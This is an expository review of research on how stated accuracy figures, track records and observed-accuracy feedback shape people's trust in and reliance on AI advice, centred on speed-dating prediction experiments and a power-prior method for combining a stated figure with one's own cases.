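# Stated accuracy, track records and performance displays as substitutes for experienced feedback on AI

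## What a performance figure would have to replace

People who take advice from an AI system often never learn whether it was right. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep part of her deposit because of a worn carpet. The chatbot says he may, she drops the matter, and no lawyer or court reviews it. If the answer was wrong, she has lost money without knowing it, and she will trust the chatbot just as much when she brings it her next legal question.

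Her situation is common. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that people who use a model for college admissions, long-term investment or matchmaking may have to wait a long time before they can judge its advice. Some outcomes never happen. A college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice, for example, cannot find out how she would have done there. In other cases the user has the result but cannot judge it, as when someone has a letter translated into a language he does not know. This last problem often arises with chat assistants, because people mostly ask them about things they do not already know.

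The lack of feedback matters because people do not reliably recognize a bad adviser without it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that participants kept following an assistant that was wrong every time, as long as nobody told them the results. Developers can get information that users lack by testing a system on cases with known answers, and they can show every user the outcome. Whether this can replace feedback from experience depends on what users would have learned from that feedback.

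### What feedback gives a user

Experienced feedback means learning after each case whether the system was right. Suppose the tenant has a lawyer friend who checks every answer. If 20 of the first 25 answers are right, the tenant can estimate the chatbot's overall accuracy at 80%. Researchers call this the observed accuracy, the share of right answers on the cases that a user has worked through. The estimate is rough, because a system with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to a little over 90% could easily produce 20 right answers out of 25.

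She also learns where the errors fall. If the chatbot got all 15 of her tenancy questions right but only 5 of her 10 tax questions, its overall accuracy of 80% doesn't describe either subject. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system can handle and those it can't. They argue that good joint decisions depend on the user knowing where that line is. Lee and See use an older term, "functional specificity", in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on aircraft autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It means the degree to which a person's trust follows the capabilities of a machine's separate functions rather than those of the machine as a whole.

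If she writes down her own answer before asking the chatbot, the lawyer's verdicts also show how she compares with it. In the experiment reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants without outcome feedback could not make this comparison, so they could not know whether following the AI was helping or hurting them. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone has a reason to defer to an AI that is 80% accurate, while someone who would be right 90% of the time has a reason not to.

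A little arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Take yes/no questions, and let the system's accuracy be a, the user's h, and the share of questions on which they differ d. When they differ, exactly one of them is right. The gap a − h is therefore the share of all questions on which the system alone is right, minus the share on which the user alone is right. It follows that the system wins a fraction

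1/2 + (a − h) / (2d)

of the disagreements. With a = 80%, h = 70% and d = 30%, that is two thirds. With h = 90% instead, it is one third. The user can count d without any help. She cannot work out a or h without the truth, and a stated figure supplies only a.

### Four substitutes

Stated accuracy is a figure given to users for how often the system was right on earlier cases they did not see. It usually comes from held-out data, which are cases the developers kept out of training and used to measure the model. A track record shows the system's past results, as one total or broken down by kind of task. A running score is a total that grows as the user works. In a periodic feedback round, the user learns the truth about a batch of cases every so often and works without feedback in between.

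| Substitute | Overall accuracy | Where the errors fall | Comparison with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Yes, for the test cases | No | No |
| Track record by kind of task | Yes, if the user knows her own mix of tasks | Yes, as finely as the categories divide the work | Only with her own record beside it |
| Running score | Yes, for her own cases | Only if she sees it move after each case | Only if it also counts her own answers |
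| Periodic feedback round | Roughly, from a few cases | In part | Yes, if she answered before seeing the advice |

How often a chatbot is right for a particular user depends on her mix of tasks. Someone who asks the tenant's chatbot nine tax questions for every tenancy question should expect it to be right about 55% of the time, even though its overall accuracy is 80%. A breakdown by topic lets her make that correction, but each figure is based on fewer test cases and is therefore less certain than the total.

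A running score that updates after every case is a form of experienced feedback, because the user can tell from each change whether the last answer was right. If the score updates only every twenty cases, the user can't tell which answers were wrong. Both kinds of score, like a feedback round, require someone to know the correct answers for the user's own cases. The tenant can have a running score or a feedback round only if the provider gives her practice questions with known answers, and then she has to ask how closely those questions resemble her own. Stated accuracy and a track record don't require correct answers for her cases, so they are the easiest to offer where feedback is missing.

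A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. Like feedback on error patterns, it applies to single cases, but users can rely on it as stated only if the estimates match how often the answers are right.

### Trust, reliance and two fractions

Experiments on these substitutes measure different things under similar names. Trust is how far users say they believe in the system, usually on a rating scale, and reliance is whether their final answer follows the system's. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They explain that an operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it would take more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since a user who has no idea of the answer may accept the system's while having little trust in it.

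Lu and Yin measure reliance in two ways that recur throughout this research. The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks on which the user's final answer matches the system's. The switch fraction is the share of tasks on which the user changed to the system's answer, out of those where her first answer differed from it.

Suppose a user answers ten yes/no questions, seeing the system's answer to each before giving her final one. Her first answer matches the system's on six questions, and five of those shared answers are right. On the other four, each is right twice, so each alone would score seven out of ten. If she keeps the six matching answers, her final score depends on how she resolves the four disagreements.

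| On the four disagreements, the user | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps her own answer every time | 6/10 | 0/4 | 7 |
| switches on the two where the system is right | 8/10 | 2/4 | 9 |
| switches on the two where the system is wrong | 8/10 | 2/4 | 5 |
| switches every time | 10/10 | 4/4 | 7 |

The agreement fraction is 6/10 even for a user who ignores the system, because the two often give the same answer. The switch fraction excludes these coincidental matches, so it is the stricter test of influence. It still does not measure trust, since a user can switch out of self-doubt. *Why not both?* (2023) explains the difference between trust and reliance through the interaction between the person's confidence and the model's.

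Neither fraction shows whether the user relied on the system at the right moments. The two middle rows of the table are identical on both measures but differ by four right answers. The user who agrees with the system on all ten tasks gets seven right, no more than the user who ignores it and agrees on six. So an experiment in which a performance figure raises agreement from 60% to 80% shows that the figure influences people. Showing that it improves their decisions requires separate counts for the cases where the system was right and those where it was wrong.

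The goal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system when it is more likely than oneself to be right, and not otherwise. The standard is likelihood because people can't be expected to know in advance which answers will turn out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not, leads to contradictions. In many studies, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the common definition to such studies find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying too much.

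Their alternative starts from the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when the two differ, which is in effect the switch fraction. They compare it with the level a perfectly rational person would choose on the same information, and they split the shortfall in performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. In the table, a user with clues good enough to tell the four disagreements apart could score at most nine. If she always switched or never switched, she would get two fewer answers right, all of it reliance loss. If she switched on exactly the wrong two, she would get four fewer right, all of it discrimination loss.

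Guo and colleagues name accuracy on held-out data as a possible remedy for users who misjudge how often the AI is right. An accuracy figure helps these users set their overall level of reliance, but it doesn't help them decide which disagreements to settle in the AI's favor. A user who knows only the totals should follow the AI in every disagreement or in none, depending on which of them is more accurate. To be more selective, she has to use her own sense of which cases she finds easy, or case-by-case information such as a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between enhancing trust and calibrating it. High accuracy scores can increase people's trust and still leave them unable to say which answers deserve it.

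### Combining a figure with one's own cases

Many users are not entirely without feedback. They have a stated figure and a handful of cases that they happened to be able to check. Let the stated accuracy be s, from N held-out cases, and let the user know that the system was right on k of n cases of her own. A standard estimate of its accuracy on her kind of case is

(wNs + k) / (wN + n)

Ns is the number of held-out cases the system got right, and k is the number of her own cases it got right. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how closely the held-out cases resemble hers. At w = 1, a held-out case counts as much as one she has checked herself; at w = 0.1, ten held-out cases count as one; at w = 0, she ignores the stated figure. The numerator counts right answers and the denominator counts cases, with the held-out cases weighted by w in both.

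Suppose the provider states 92% accuracy from 1,000 cases, and the user has seen 15 right answers out of 25, or 60%. Let w be the weight the user gives each of the provider's cases relative to one of their own. The combined estimate is 91% if w = 1, 86% if w = 0.1, 69% if w = 0.01, and 60% if w = 0. A user who stays close to the stated figure and one who nearly ignores it can both be reasoning correctly if they differ about w. It is therefore hard to show that people overweight their own experience just from how much it moved them. People may also act differently on a probability they are told than on one they learn from a run of outcomes, which psychologists call the description–experience gap.

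The formula comes from the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced for using old data in the analysis of new data. Statisticians often apply it to clinical trials. It raises the likelihood of the old data, here θ^(Ns) (1 − θ)^(N(1−s)) for an unknown accuracy θ, to the power w. Multiplying the result by the likelihood of the new data, θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), and by the initial prior used in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) gives a beta distribution whose mean is the estimate above. For medicine, *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets this as including w × N patients from the old study in the analysis, in addition to those in the new one.

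The user must also judge w from evidence, and her own results are weak evidence for it. Pawel and colleagues took two drug trials in which 71.5% and 70.9% of patients on the same drug had the outcome of interest, and estimated the weight from the data. The result was close to their starting assumption that every weight was equally plausible. They proved that this happens even with enormous samples that match perfectly, because two data sets provide only one comparison. When old and new data conflict, however, the estimated weight can fall towards zero. A user therefore learns little about w when her results match the stated figure, but more when they contradict it. One remedy they suggest is to set the weight from outside knowledge of how similar the data sets are. For an AI system, that would mean knowing who chose the test cases, what subjects and languages they covered, and whether the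 developers have changed the model since.

A large test does not make up for a poor match between the test cases and the user's own. In the preprint *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, Reznik (2026) derives the weight on old cases that gives the best predictions when the difference between old and new cases is known. For right-or-wrong data it is 1 / (2ND + 1), where N is the number of old cases and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. However large N grows, the old cases are never worth more than 1 / (2D) new ones. If the true success rate in the new cases is 50%, 1,000 old cases are worth about six new ones when the old rate was 30%, and about 91 when it was 45%. A user who knew D would hardly need the estimate. Reznik replies that a guess to within an order of magnitude is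 good enough, and that the spread among several old studies can supply one. A provider who reported results on several different test sets would give users a similar basis for guessing D.

All of this assumes that the system stays the same. If its accuracy drifts or the developers replace the model, the user's own k and n become outdated too, and she should discount them.

For the tenant, n is zero, so the formula returns s for any positive weight she chooses. The weight affects only how sure she should be. At w = 0.01, she should be about as confident in a figure of 92% from a thousand test questions as in one from ten questions of her own. If she suspects that the test questions were easier than hers, she should expect less than 92%, but the formula has no term for how much less.

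## The speed-dating experiments: stated against observed accuracy

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran three experiments with almost 3,800 people for *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Participants read a model's stated accuracy, worked through twenty cases with the model, and then saw how many of the twenty it had got right. The experiments are an obvious place to test the claim that observed accuracy outweighs stated accuracy.

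### Forty dates and one feedback screen

The subjects were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They predicted the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, a subject read one participant's profile, which gave basic facts such as age, race and field of study. It also showed how the participant had divided 100 points among six qualities in a partner, such as attractiveness and sincerity, and how they had rated the person they met on the same six. The subject predicted whether the participant would want to see that person again, then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. The participants had recorded their real decisions, so every prediction could be checked.

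The forty tasks came in two phases of twenty. Subjects did not learn in either phase whether any single answer was right. Between the phases, they saw a feedback screen with their own accuracy and the model's observed accuracy across the first twenty tasks.

| Experiment | Subjects | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy in the first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% |
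| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% |

For each phase, the researchers computed every subject's agreement fraction and switch fraction. They asked subjects to rate their trust in the model from 1 to 10 only at the end, so subjects rated their trust in the first phase after seeing the feedback screen. The two fractions are therefore better evidence of the effect of stated accuracy alone.

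### Experiment 1: the same model under five descriptions

In Experiment 1, all participants saw the same forty dates and the same forty predictions, and the model was right on 16 of the first 20. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been correct on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of "a large data set of speed dating participants", and saw a reminder of that figure with each prediction. Half of the groups could earn ten cents for every correct final answer, on top of a flat $1.50.

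All four stated accuracies were true. Yin and colleagues trained four models, measured their accuracy on 500 held-out participants, and showed subjects forty dates on which the models made identical predictions. The forty dates were therefore not a random sample of the held-out cases, so a model that was 60% accurate on those cases could be right 80% of the time in the experiment.

Before the feedback screen, subjects who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure, so the groups formed two clusters. A stated accuracy of 60% made no detectable difference compared with no figure. The bonus also had no detectable effect.

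To measure how much the stated figure mattered, the researchers used η² (eta squared), the share of the variation among subjects that goes with the group they are in. It is the sum of the squared distances between each subject's group average and the overall average, divided by the same sum computed from the subjects' individual scores. It ranges from 0, when all groups have the same average, to 1, when the groups differ but everyone within a group behaves identically. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls effect sizes of this kind the most important outcome of an empirical study. A p-value, by contrast, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one found if the factor had no effect, and with enough subjects it can be tiny even when the difference is trivial.

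| Effect of stated accuracy on | η² before the screen | η² after the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Trust rating | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. The rest came from other differences, such as how readily people change their minds. Both effects are statistically significant.

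After the screen, the groups' average switch fractions were about half as far apart as before, relative to the spread among subjects within a group. The typical distance of a group's average from the overall average, in units of that spread, is √(η² / (1 − η²)), which fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The drop in η² from 0.061 to 0.014, about three quarters, exaggerates the change because η² is built from squares.

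The gap between the groups must have narrowed because subjects who had read a low accuracy figure or none caught up, not because those who had read a high one lost faith in the model. In all ten groups (five descriptions, with and without the bonus), subjects followed the model more in the second phase than in the first. The rise in the agreement fraction was significant in every group. The rise in the switch fraction was significant in seven, and the other three had all read 90% or 95%.

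It is uncertain how much of this was due to the screen, because every subject saw it. A group that worked straight through all forty tasks would have shown whether people follow a model more because they have grown used to it. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the weaker effect of stated accuracy, since the reminders continued throughout the second phase.

Yin and colleagues report how often subjects followed the model, without separating the cases where it was right from those where it was wrong. The subjects' own scores give some idea of whether following it helped. Only 68 of the 1,994 were at least as accurate as the model in the first phase. When Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same kind of task, unaided subjects were right on 54% of the dates in one phase and 63% in the other. Take a subject with an accuracy of 60%. If her errors have nothing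 to do with the model's, she will disagree with an 80% model on 44% of the dates, and the model will be right in

1/2 + (0.80 − 0.60) / (2 × 0.44) = 73%

of those disagreements. Unless she can tell which dates she judges well, she should switch every time. Yet the average switch fraction stayed below about 0.6 in every group. On these forty dates, a high stated figure therefore probably moved people in a helpful direction, and an honest 60% probably cost them correct answers.

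### Experiments 2 and 3: a worse record and a perfect one

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with two stated figures, 60% and 90%, and two new sets of dates. The model was right on 11 of the first 20 dates (55%) in one set and on all 20 in the other. Before the screen, the stated figure again affected switching in both halves of the experiment. It still did after a perfect score (p = 0.0000016), but after a score of 55%, switching did not differ significantly between subjects who had read 60% and those who had read 90% (p = 0.515).

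The stated figure may still have mattered. With about 190 people seeing each combination of figures, a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the effect that remained after the screen in Experiment 1, would be statistically significant only about two times in three. The two halves of the experiment also used different dates, so Yin and colleagues could not compare them directly to test whether the effect was smaller after 55% than after 100%. Rechkemmer and Yin later made that comparison on a common set of dates and found that the stated figure had more influence after a high observed accuracy.

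Experiment 3 was the first of the three to show the effect of observed accuracy. Subjects read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, and it was then right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty dates. In the second phase, everyone saw the same dates and the same predictions, 80% of which were right, so any difference in how often they followed the model must have come from what they had read and seen earlier.

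Observed accuracy strongly affected the switch fraction at both stated levels (p = 0.0000000034 at a stated 50%, and smaller still at 90%). It also affected the agreement fraction and the trust ratings. Among subjects with the same observed accuracy, those who had read a stated accuracy of 90% still followed the model more than those who had read 50%, even when it had scored only 55%. The researchers describe this effect as substantial but give no number. They suspect the effect did not appear in Experiment 2 among subjects who observed 55% accuracy because the stated accuracies were only 30 points apart, compared with 40 in Experiment 3.

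### What subjects compared the model with

Yin and colleagues then went back to the first two experiments and considered three explanations of how people revise their trust after seeing such a screen.

- **Stated against observed.** Subjects trust the model more if it did better than its stated accuracy, and less if it did worse.
- **Self against stated.** Subjects trust the model more if its stated accuracy is higher than the score they themselves achieved, and less if it is lower.
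- **Self against observed.** Subjects trust the model more if it scored higher than they did on the same twenty tasks, and less if it scored lower.

In Experiment 1, subjects who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it slightly more after they saw an accuracy of 80%. If they had mainly compared the observed accuracy with the stated one, they should have lost trust.

To test whether subjects compared themselves with the stated figure, the researchers looked at people whose own score lay between the stated accuracy and the observed 80%. For example, someone who scored 70% with a model described as 60% accurate had beaten the stated figure, so she should have followed the model less if she was comparing herself with it. But among the 176 such subjects, the average switch fraction rose in all four groups, by 0.11 to 0.23. The rise was significant in the two groups that had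 read 60%, which had 75 and 71 people. The two groups that had read 70% had only 14 and 16.

That leaves the comparison between one's own score and the model's observed score. This is a sensible way to decide whose prediction to use when the two disagree, because the feedback screen gave subjects estimates of both accuracies on the same twenty cases. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest having people make some predictions of their own before they start using a model, so that they learn how accurate they are.

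The main evidence for this explanation is that the other two failed. It implies that trust should fall among people who outscore the model, but almost nobody in Experiment 1 did. It implies that trust should rise among the other 97%, but that would also happen if people simply came to follow the model more with practice. The three groups without a significant rise in switching also complicate the explanation. The model had fallen short of its stated accuracy in all three, so some subjects may have trusted it less for that while also noticing that it had outscored them.

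Experiment 2 has a clearer case of this. Some subjects had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and scored below 55% themselves. The model had still beaten them, so they should have followed it more. Their agreement fraction rose by 0.017, their switch fraction fell by 0.012, and their trust ratings fell by 0.36 points out of ten, but none of these changes was significant. Part of the reason may be that the model was only slightly more accurate than a subject who scored, say, 50%, so there was little to gain from following it. But subjects who had read 60% and saw the same 55% faced equally small margins, and Yin and colleagues report no exception for them. Disappointment that the model fell so far short of 90% is therefore the more likely cause, though a null result in a subgroup is weak evidence for it.

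### Does observed accuracy outweigh stated accuracy?

None of the three experiments directly tested the effect of stated accuracy against that of observed accuracy. In Experiment 1, everyone saw the same observed accuracy, so the drop in η² shows that stated accuracy lost influence, but not how much influence observed accuracy had. The same is true within each half of Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, both varied, but the researchers tested them separately and reported p-values only for observed accuracy.

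Those p-values can be converted to effect sizes with the formula η² = 1 − p^(2/(n − 3)), which applies to three groups with n subjects in all. If half of the 1,042 subjects read each stated figure, observed accuracy accounted for 7% of the variation in switching at a stated 50% and 8% at a stated 90%. In Experiment 1, after the screen, stated accuracy accounted for 1.4%. This suggests that observed accuracy had the larger effect, but the comparison is between two experiments, and the observed figures covered a wider range (45 points) than the stated ones (35).

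Rechkemmer and Yin measured both effects in one experiment, again after a feedback screen. Raising the observed accuracy from 55% to 95% increased the switch fraction by 0.75 standard deviations, while raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased it by 0.19. Observed accuracy therefore had about three times as large an effect per percentage point. The same changes increased subjects' beliefs about how likely the model's answers were to be right by 0.45 and 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect of observed accuracy on beliefs was only about a quarter larger per point.

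A figure for the last twenty cases seems to influence behaviour more than a figure for earlier cases. This finding is narrower than the claim about "observed" accuracy suggests, because subjects never found out which predictions were right. They could only have sensed the model's accuracy from how often it agreed with them, which is a poor guide. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports an earlier experiment that compared people who got feedback after every trial with people who got none. Those with feedback trusted accurate advisers more. Without feedback, an adviser's accuracy made no difference to trust, and people gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

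Subjects in the speed-dating experiments probably learned the model's observed accuracy from an on-screen total, a track record of twenty cases. The experiments therefore compare two figures that the experimenters reported. They do not show how either figure would compare with experienced feedback, which people do get in some research on warning systems.

The two figures also differed in more than their source. The observed figure was recent, it concerned dates that the subject had judged herself, and, most importantly, it appeared next to her own score. A subject who has just learned that she was right on 60% of the dates, and who knows only the totals, should defer to the model in every disagreement, whether its accuracy is 80% or 90%. A stated accuracy of 90% that influenced her before she saw the screen may therefore no longer affect her choices, even if she still believes it. Observed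 accuracy could seem to displace stated accuracy partly because people found out how poor their own predictions were. A version of the screen without the subject's own score would separate the two effects, but all subjects saw both totals.

Later accounts omit some of these details. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive classification mistakes, the effect of stated accuracy in these experiments "decreased when users experienced a lower accuracy in practice". In Experiment 1, the effect decreased across groups, whether 80% was lower than the accuracy they had been told, higher than it, or the first figure they had seen. Users also learned the observed accuracy from a number on a screen.

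### How far twenty cases should move someone

Even if observed accuracy has the larger effect, people are only making a mistake if they give it more weight than it deserves. The combining formula, (wNs + k) / (wN + n), helps to judge this. Suppose a model's stated accuracy is 90%, from 500 held-out cases, and it then gets 11 of a subject's 20 cases right. If she counts each held-out case as fully as one of her own (w = 1), her estimate should be

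(450 + 11) / (500 + 20) = 0.89.

If she sets w at 0.04, the estimate is

(18 + 11) / (20 + 20) = 0.73.

*hdbayes* (2025), which describes statistical software for this kind of analysis, calls wN the effective sample size. Here it is 20, so the held-out cases have the same total weight as her own cases, and the estimate is halfway between 90% and 55%. Subjects in the experiments could not have done this calculation exactly, because they read only that the data set was large.

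The table gives the same estimates for the stated and observed figures in the first two experiments. The last column gives the probability of a score at least as far from the stated figure as the observed one, in the same direction, if the stated accuracy held for the subject's cases.

| Stated | Right out of 20 | Estimate, w = 1 | Estimate, w = 0.04 | Chance of such a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
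| 90% | 11 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 13% |
| 90% | 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 12% |
| 60% | 11 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 60% | 16 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 60% | 20 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 4 in 100,000 |

A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right about 6 times in 100,000. A subject who sees a score of 11 has good reason to think that the 90% doesn't apply to her dates, and to choose a very low w. A model with 55% accuracy is more than 3,000 times as likely to get exactly 11 right as one with 90% accuracy. If the model's accuracy on cases like hers really were 55%, Reznik's formula would make all 500 held-out cases together worth little more than one of her own.

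A score of 16 out of 20 is much weaker evidence against a stated accuracy of 90% than a score of 11. A 90% model gets 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. A true accuracy of 80%, which fits the score best, makes exactly 16 right answers only 2.4 times as likely as 90% does. Someone with any reason to believe the stated figure should therefore keep most of that belief after seeing 16, though discarding it after 11 is reasonable. So the loss of a detectable effect after 55% in Experiment 2 is not a sign that people give too much weight to what they have just seen.

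Yin and colleagues warn that people may distrust an accurate model because of a few early mistakes, and they want designers to show how uncertain a score from a small number of tasks is. But their own subjects who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 80% followed it at least as often as before.

Subjects seem to have made a different error after seeing a perfect score. Those who had read that the model was 60% accurate still switched to it less often than those who had read 90%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 20 out of 20 right only about 4 times in 100,000, so this score contradicts a stated 60% about as strongly as 11 out of 20 contradicts a stated 90%. A subject who disregarded the 60% for this reason would estimate an accuracy close to 100%, at least as high as the estimate of someone who had read 90%. Perhaps subjects attributed the perfect score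 to luck, or perhaps a low initial description continues to influence people even when the evidence against it is strong. The switch fractions alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show what accuracy the subjects expected.

Yin and colleagues leave open how long people need to notice that a model falls short of its stated accuracy. A rough calculation gives a lower limit. Suppose a user checks every answer and starts to doubt a stated accuracy of 90% only when her results would be less than 5% likely if it were true. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, she needs about ten cases if the model is actually right 55% of the time, and about seventy if it is right 80% of the time.

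## An accuracy figure beside agreement and confidence scores

A user who never learns the right answers can still judge a system by how often it agrees with her, and many systems also show a confidence score next to each answer. How much an overall accuracy figure influences her then depends on how she interprets these cues.

### Agreement before and after an accuracy figure

Lu and Yin used the same speed-dating task to study agreement. In their first experiment, 301 people worked through twenty dates with one of three equally accurate models and got no information about its accuracy. They felt sure about these dates, and the more often the model agreed with them, the more they followed it on ten later dates, whether it was right or wrong.

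The second experiment, with 466 new subjects, added an accuracy figure. It used the same twenty dates, which came from a pilot study with 315 people. The pilot group had felt confident about these dates, and at least 80% had given the same answer to each, but the majority was wrong on six. Lu and Yin created four sets of predictions for these dates, in which the model agreed with the majority on either 10 or 16 dates and was right on either 10 or 16.

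After the twentieth date, a screen showed subjects the model's observed accuracy, either 50% or 80%. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the same ten dates, and 70% of those predictions were right. The pilot group had felt unsure about these dates, so the model had plenty of room to influence people.

Subjects who saw 80% accuracy followed the model more than those who saw 50%, by 0.39 standard deviations in the agreement fraction and 0.32 in the switch fraction. How often the model had agreed with them earlier had no significant overall effect on either measure. Unlike in the 2019 experiments, the screen did not show subjects their own score, so observed accuracy can affect reliance even when subjects are not shown their score to compare with the model's.

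The second experiment found no effect of agreement, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because the experiment covered only half the range of agreement tested in the first. In the first experiment, the model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the dates, and only the 40% and 100% groups differed significantly, by 0.49 standard deviations in switching. If the effect were proportional to the range, it would have been about 0.25 standard deviations in the second experiment, which an experiment of this size would fail to detect about one time in four.

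But the effect of agreement also seems to have changed direction. Among subjects who saw an accuracy of 80%, people switched to the model less if it had agreed with them more often. This difference was not significant by itself (p = 0.166), but the effect of agreement on switching differed significantly between the two accuracy levels (p = 0.029). Lu and Yin suggest that people begin to doubt their own ability when a model often disagrees with them and still turns out to be accurate.

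She would be right to. Suppose a model was right on 16 of 20 dates and disagreed with her on ten. It made only four mistakes, so it must have been right in at least six of the ten disagreements, and she can't have got more than 14 dates right. In general, a model with accuracy a that disagrees with the user on a share d of yes/no questions is right in at least

1 − (1 − a) / d

of the disagreements, whenever this is above zero. If it had disagreed with her on only four dates, all four mistakes could have been there, and the two numbers would tell her nothing about who was right. The table applies this to someone who answered every date as the majority did.

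| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Model right in these | Minimum she could work out from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

She would have learned the third column from experienced feedback. With just the total, she has firm grounds for deferring only in the first row.

Agreement also affected trust and reliance differently in this experiment. Subjects who saw an accuracy figure of 80% still rated the model as more competent, reliable and understandable if it had agreed with them more often, but they did not follow it more. Among subjects who saw 50%, the ratings no longer depended on agreement.

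Lu and Yin think this response to the figure helps when the figure is accurate, since it corrects people who rely too much on a model because it shares their biases. They also see a risk, as a score on a few tasks may not reflect how good the model is, and people who rely on it alone overlook what they could learn from where they agree and disagree with the model.

This warning applies more to later cases than to the twenty that the score covers. Someone who knows that the model got 16 of those right can't improve on that number by counting how often it agreed with her. But on later cases without feedback, agreement is her only new evidence, and she could use it to notice if the model got worse.

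How well it would do so depends on how often she is right when she feels sure. If she is right with probability h, and her errors have nothing to do with the model's, the two agree on a share

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

of yes/no questions. A drop of ten points in the model's accuracy then lowers agreement by 10 × (2h − 1) points. That is nine points if h is 95%, but only four if h is 70%, the majority's accuracy on the twenty dates. Over twenty cases, four points is less than one extra disagreement. Agreement should become more useful if people learn when to trust themselves. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to bring people's self-confidence into line with their accuracy and found that they then relied on an AI more rationally in some respects.

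Lu and Yin's third experiment also gave its 402 participants no accuracy figure. Confident disagreement with the model reduced reliance among people who had agreed with it mostly on dates they felt sure about, but made no significant difference among people who had agreed with it mostly on dates they were unsure of. People who know little about a subject might therefore need an accuracy figure most, since they may not rely on the model any less after the few cases where they are sure and it contradicts them.

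### What people believe and what they do

People work out agreement for themselves, whereas confidence scores come from the system. Rechkemmer and Yin tested such scores on 1,224 subjects in eight groups. The groups differed in the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy (55% or 95%) and its confidence scores (all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%). The predictions and scores came from four models the researchers trained.

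Subjects saw a confidence score with every prediction. After each date, they estimated the probability that the model was right, and the researchers call this estimate belief. The procedure otherwise followed the 2019 experiments, with the same kind of feedback screen after the twentieth date.

The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of raising each cue from its lower to its higher level. The rows for the period before the screen have two values because the models with 55% and 95% observed accuracy made different predictions on those dates.

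| Cue | Belief | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, before the screen | 0.72, 0.47 | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Stated accuracy, before the screen | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.21 |
| Confidence, after the screen | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy, after the screen | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy, after the screen | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

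Confidence had the largest effect on belief both before and after the screen, but it had no reliable effect on reliance and none at all on reported trust. The accuracy figures affected belief less and nearly everything else more. After the screen, confidence level accounted for 7% of the variation in belief and 0.1% of the variation in switching, compared with 4% and 13% for observed accuracy.

One explanation Rechkemmer and Yin consider is that people may change their answer only when their belief in the model's prediction passes some threshold, so a rise in belief need not change what they do. This can't be the whole explanation, because observed accuracy raised belief less than confidence did and still had a large effect on whether people switched answers.

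Anchoring fits the results better. Subjects read the model's estimate of its chance of being right, say 85%, and soon afterwards gave their own estimate of the same chance on the same scale. Many may have started from the model's number and adjusted it a little. If so, part of the effect on "belief" comes from the question format, and the scores convinced people less than the first column suggests. Another possibility is that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's opinion of itself.

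High confidence raised people's belief more when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. This is reasonable, since a system's estimate of its own reliability deserves more credit if the system has a good record.

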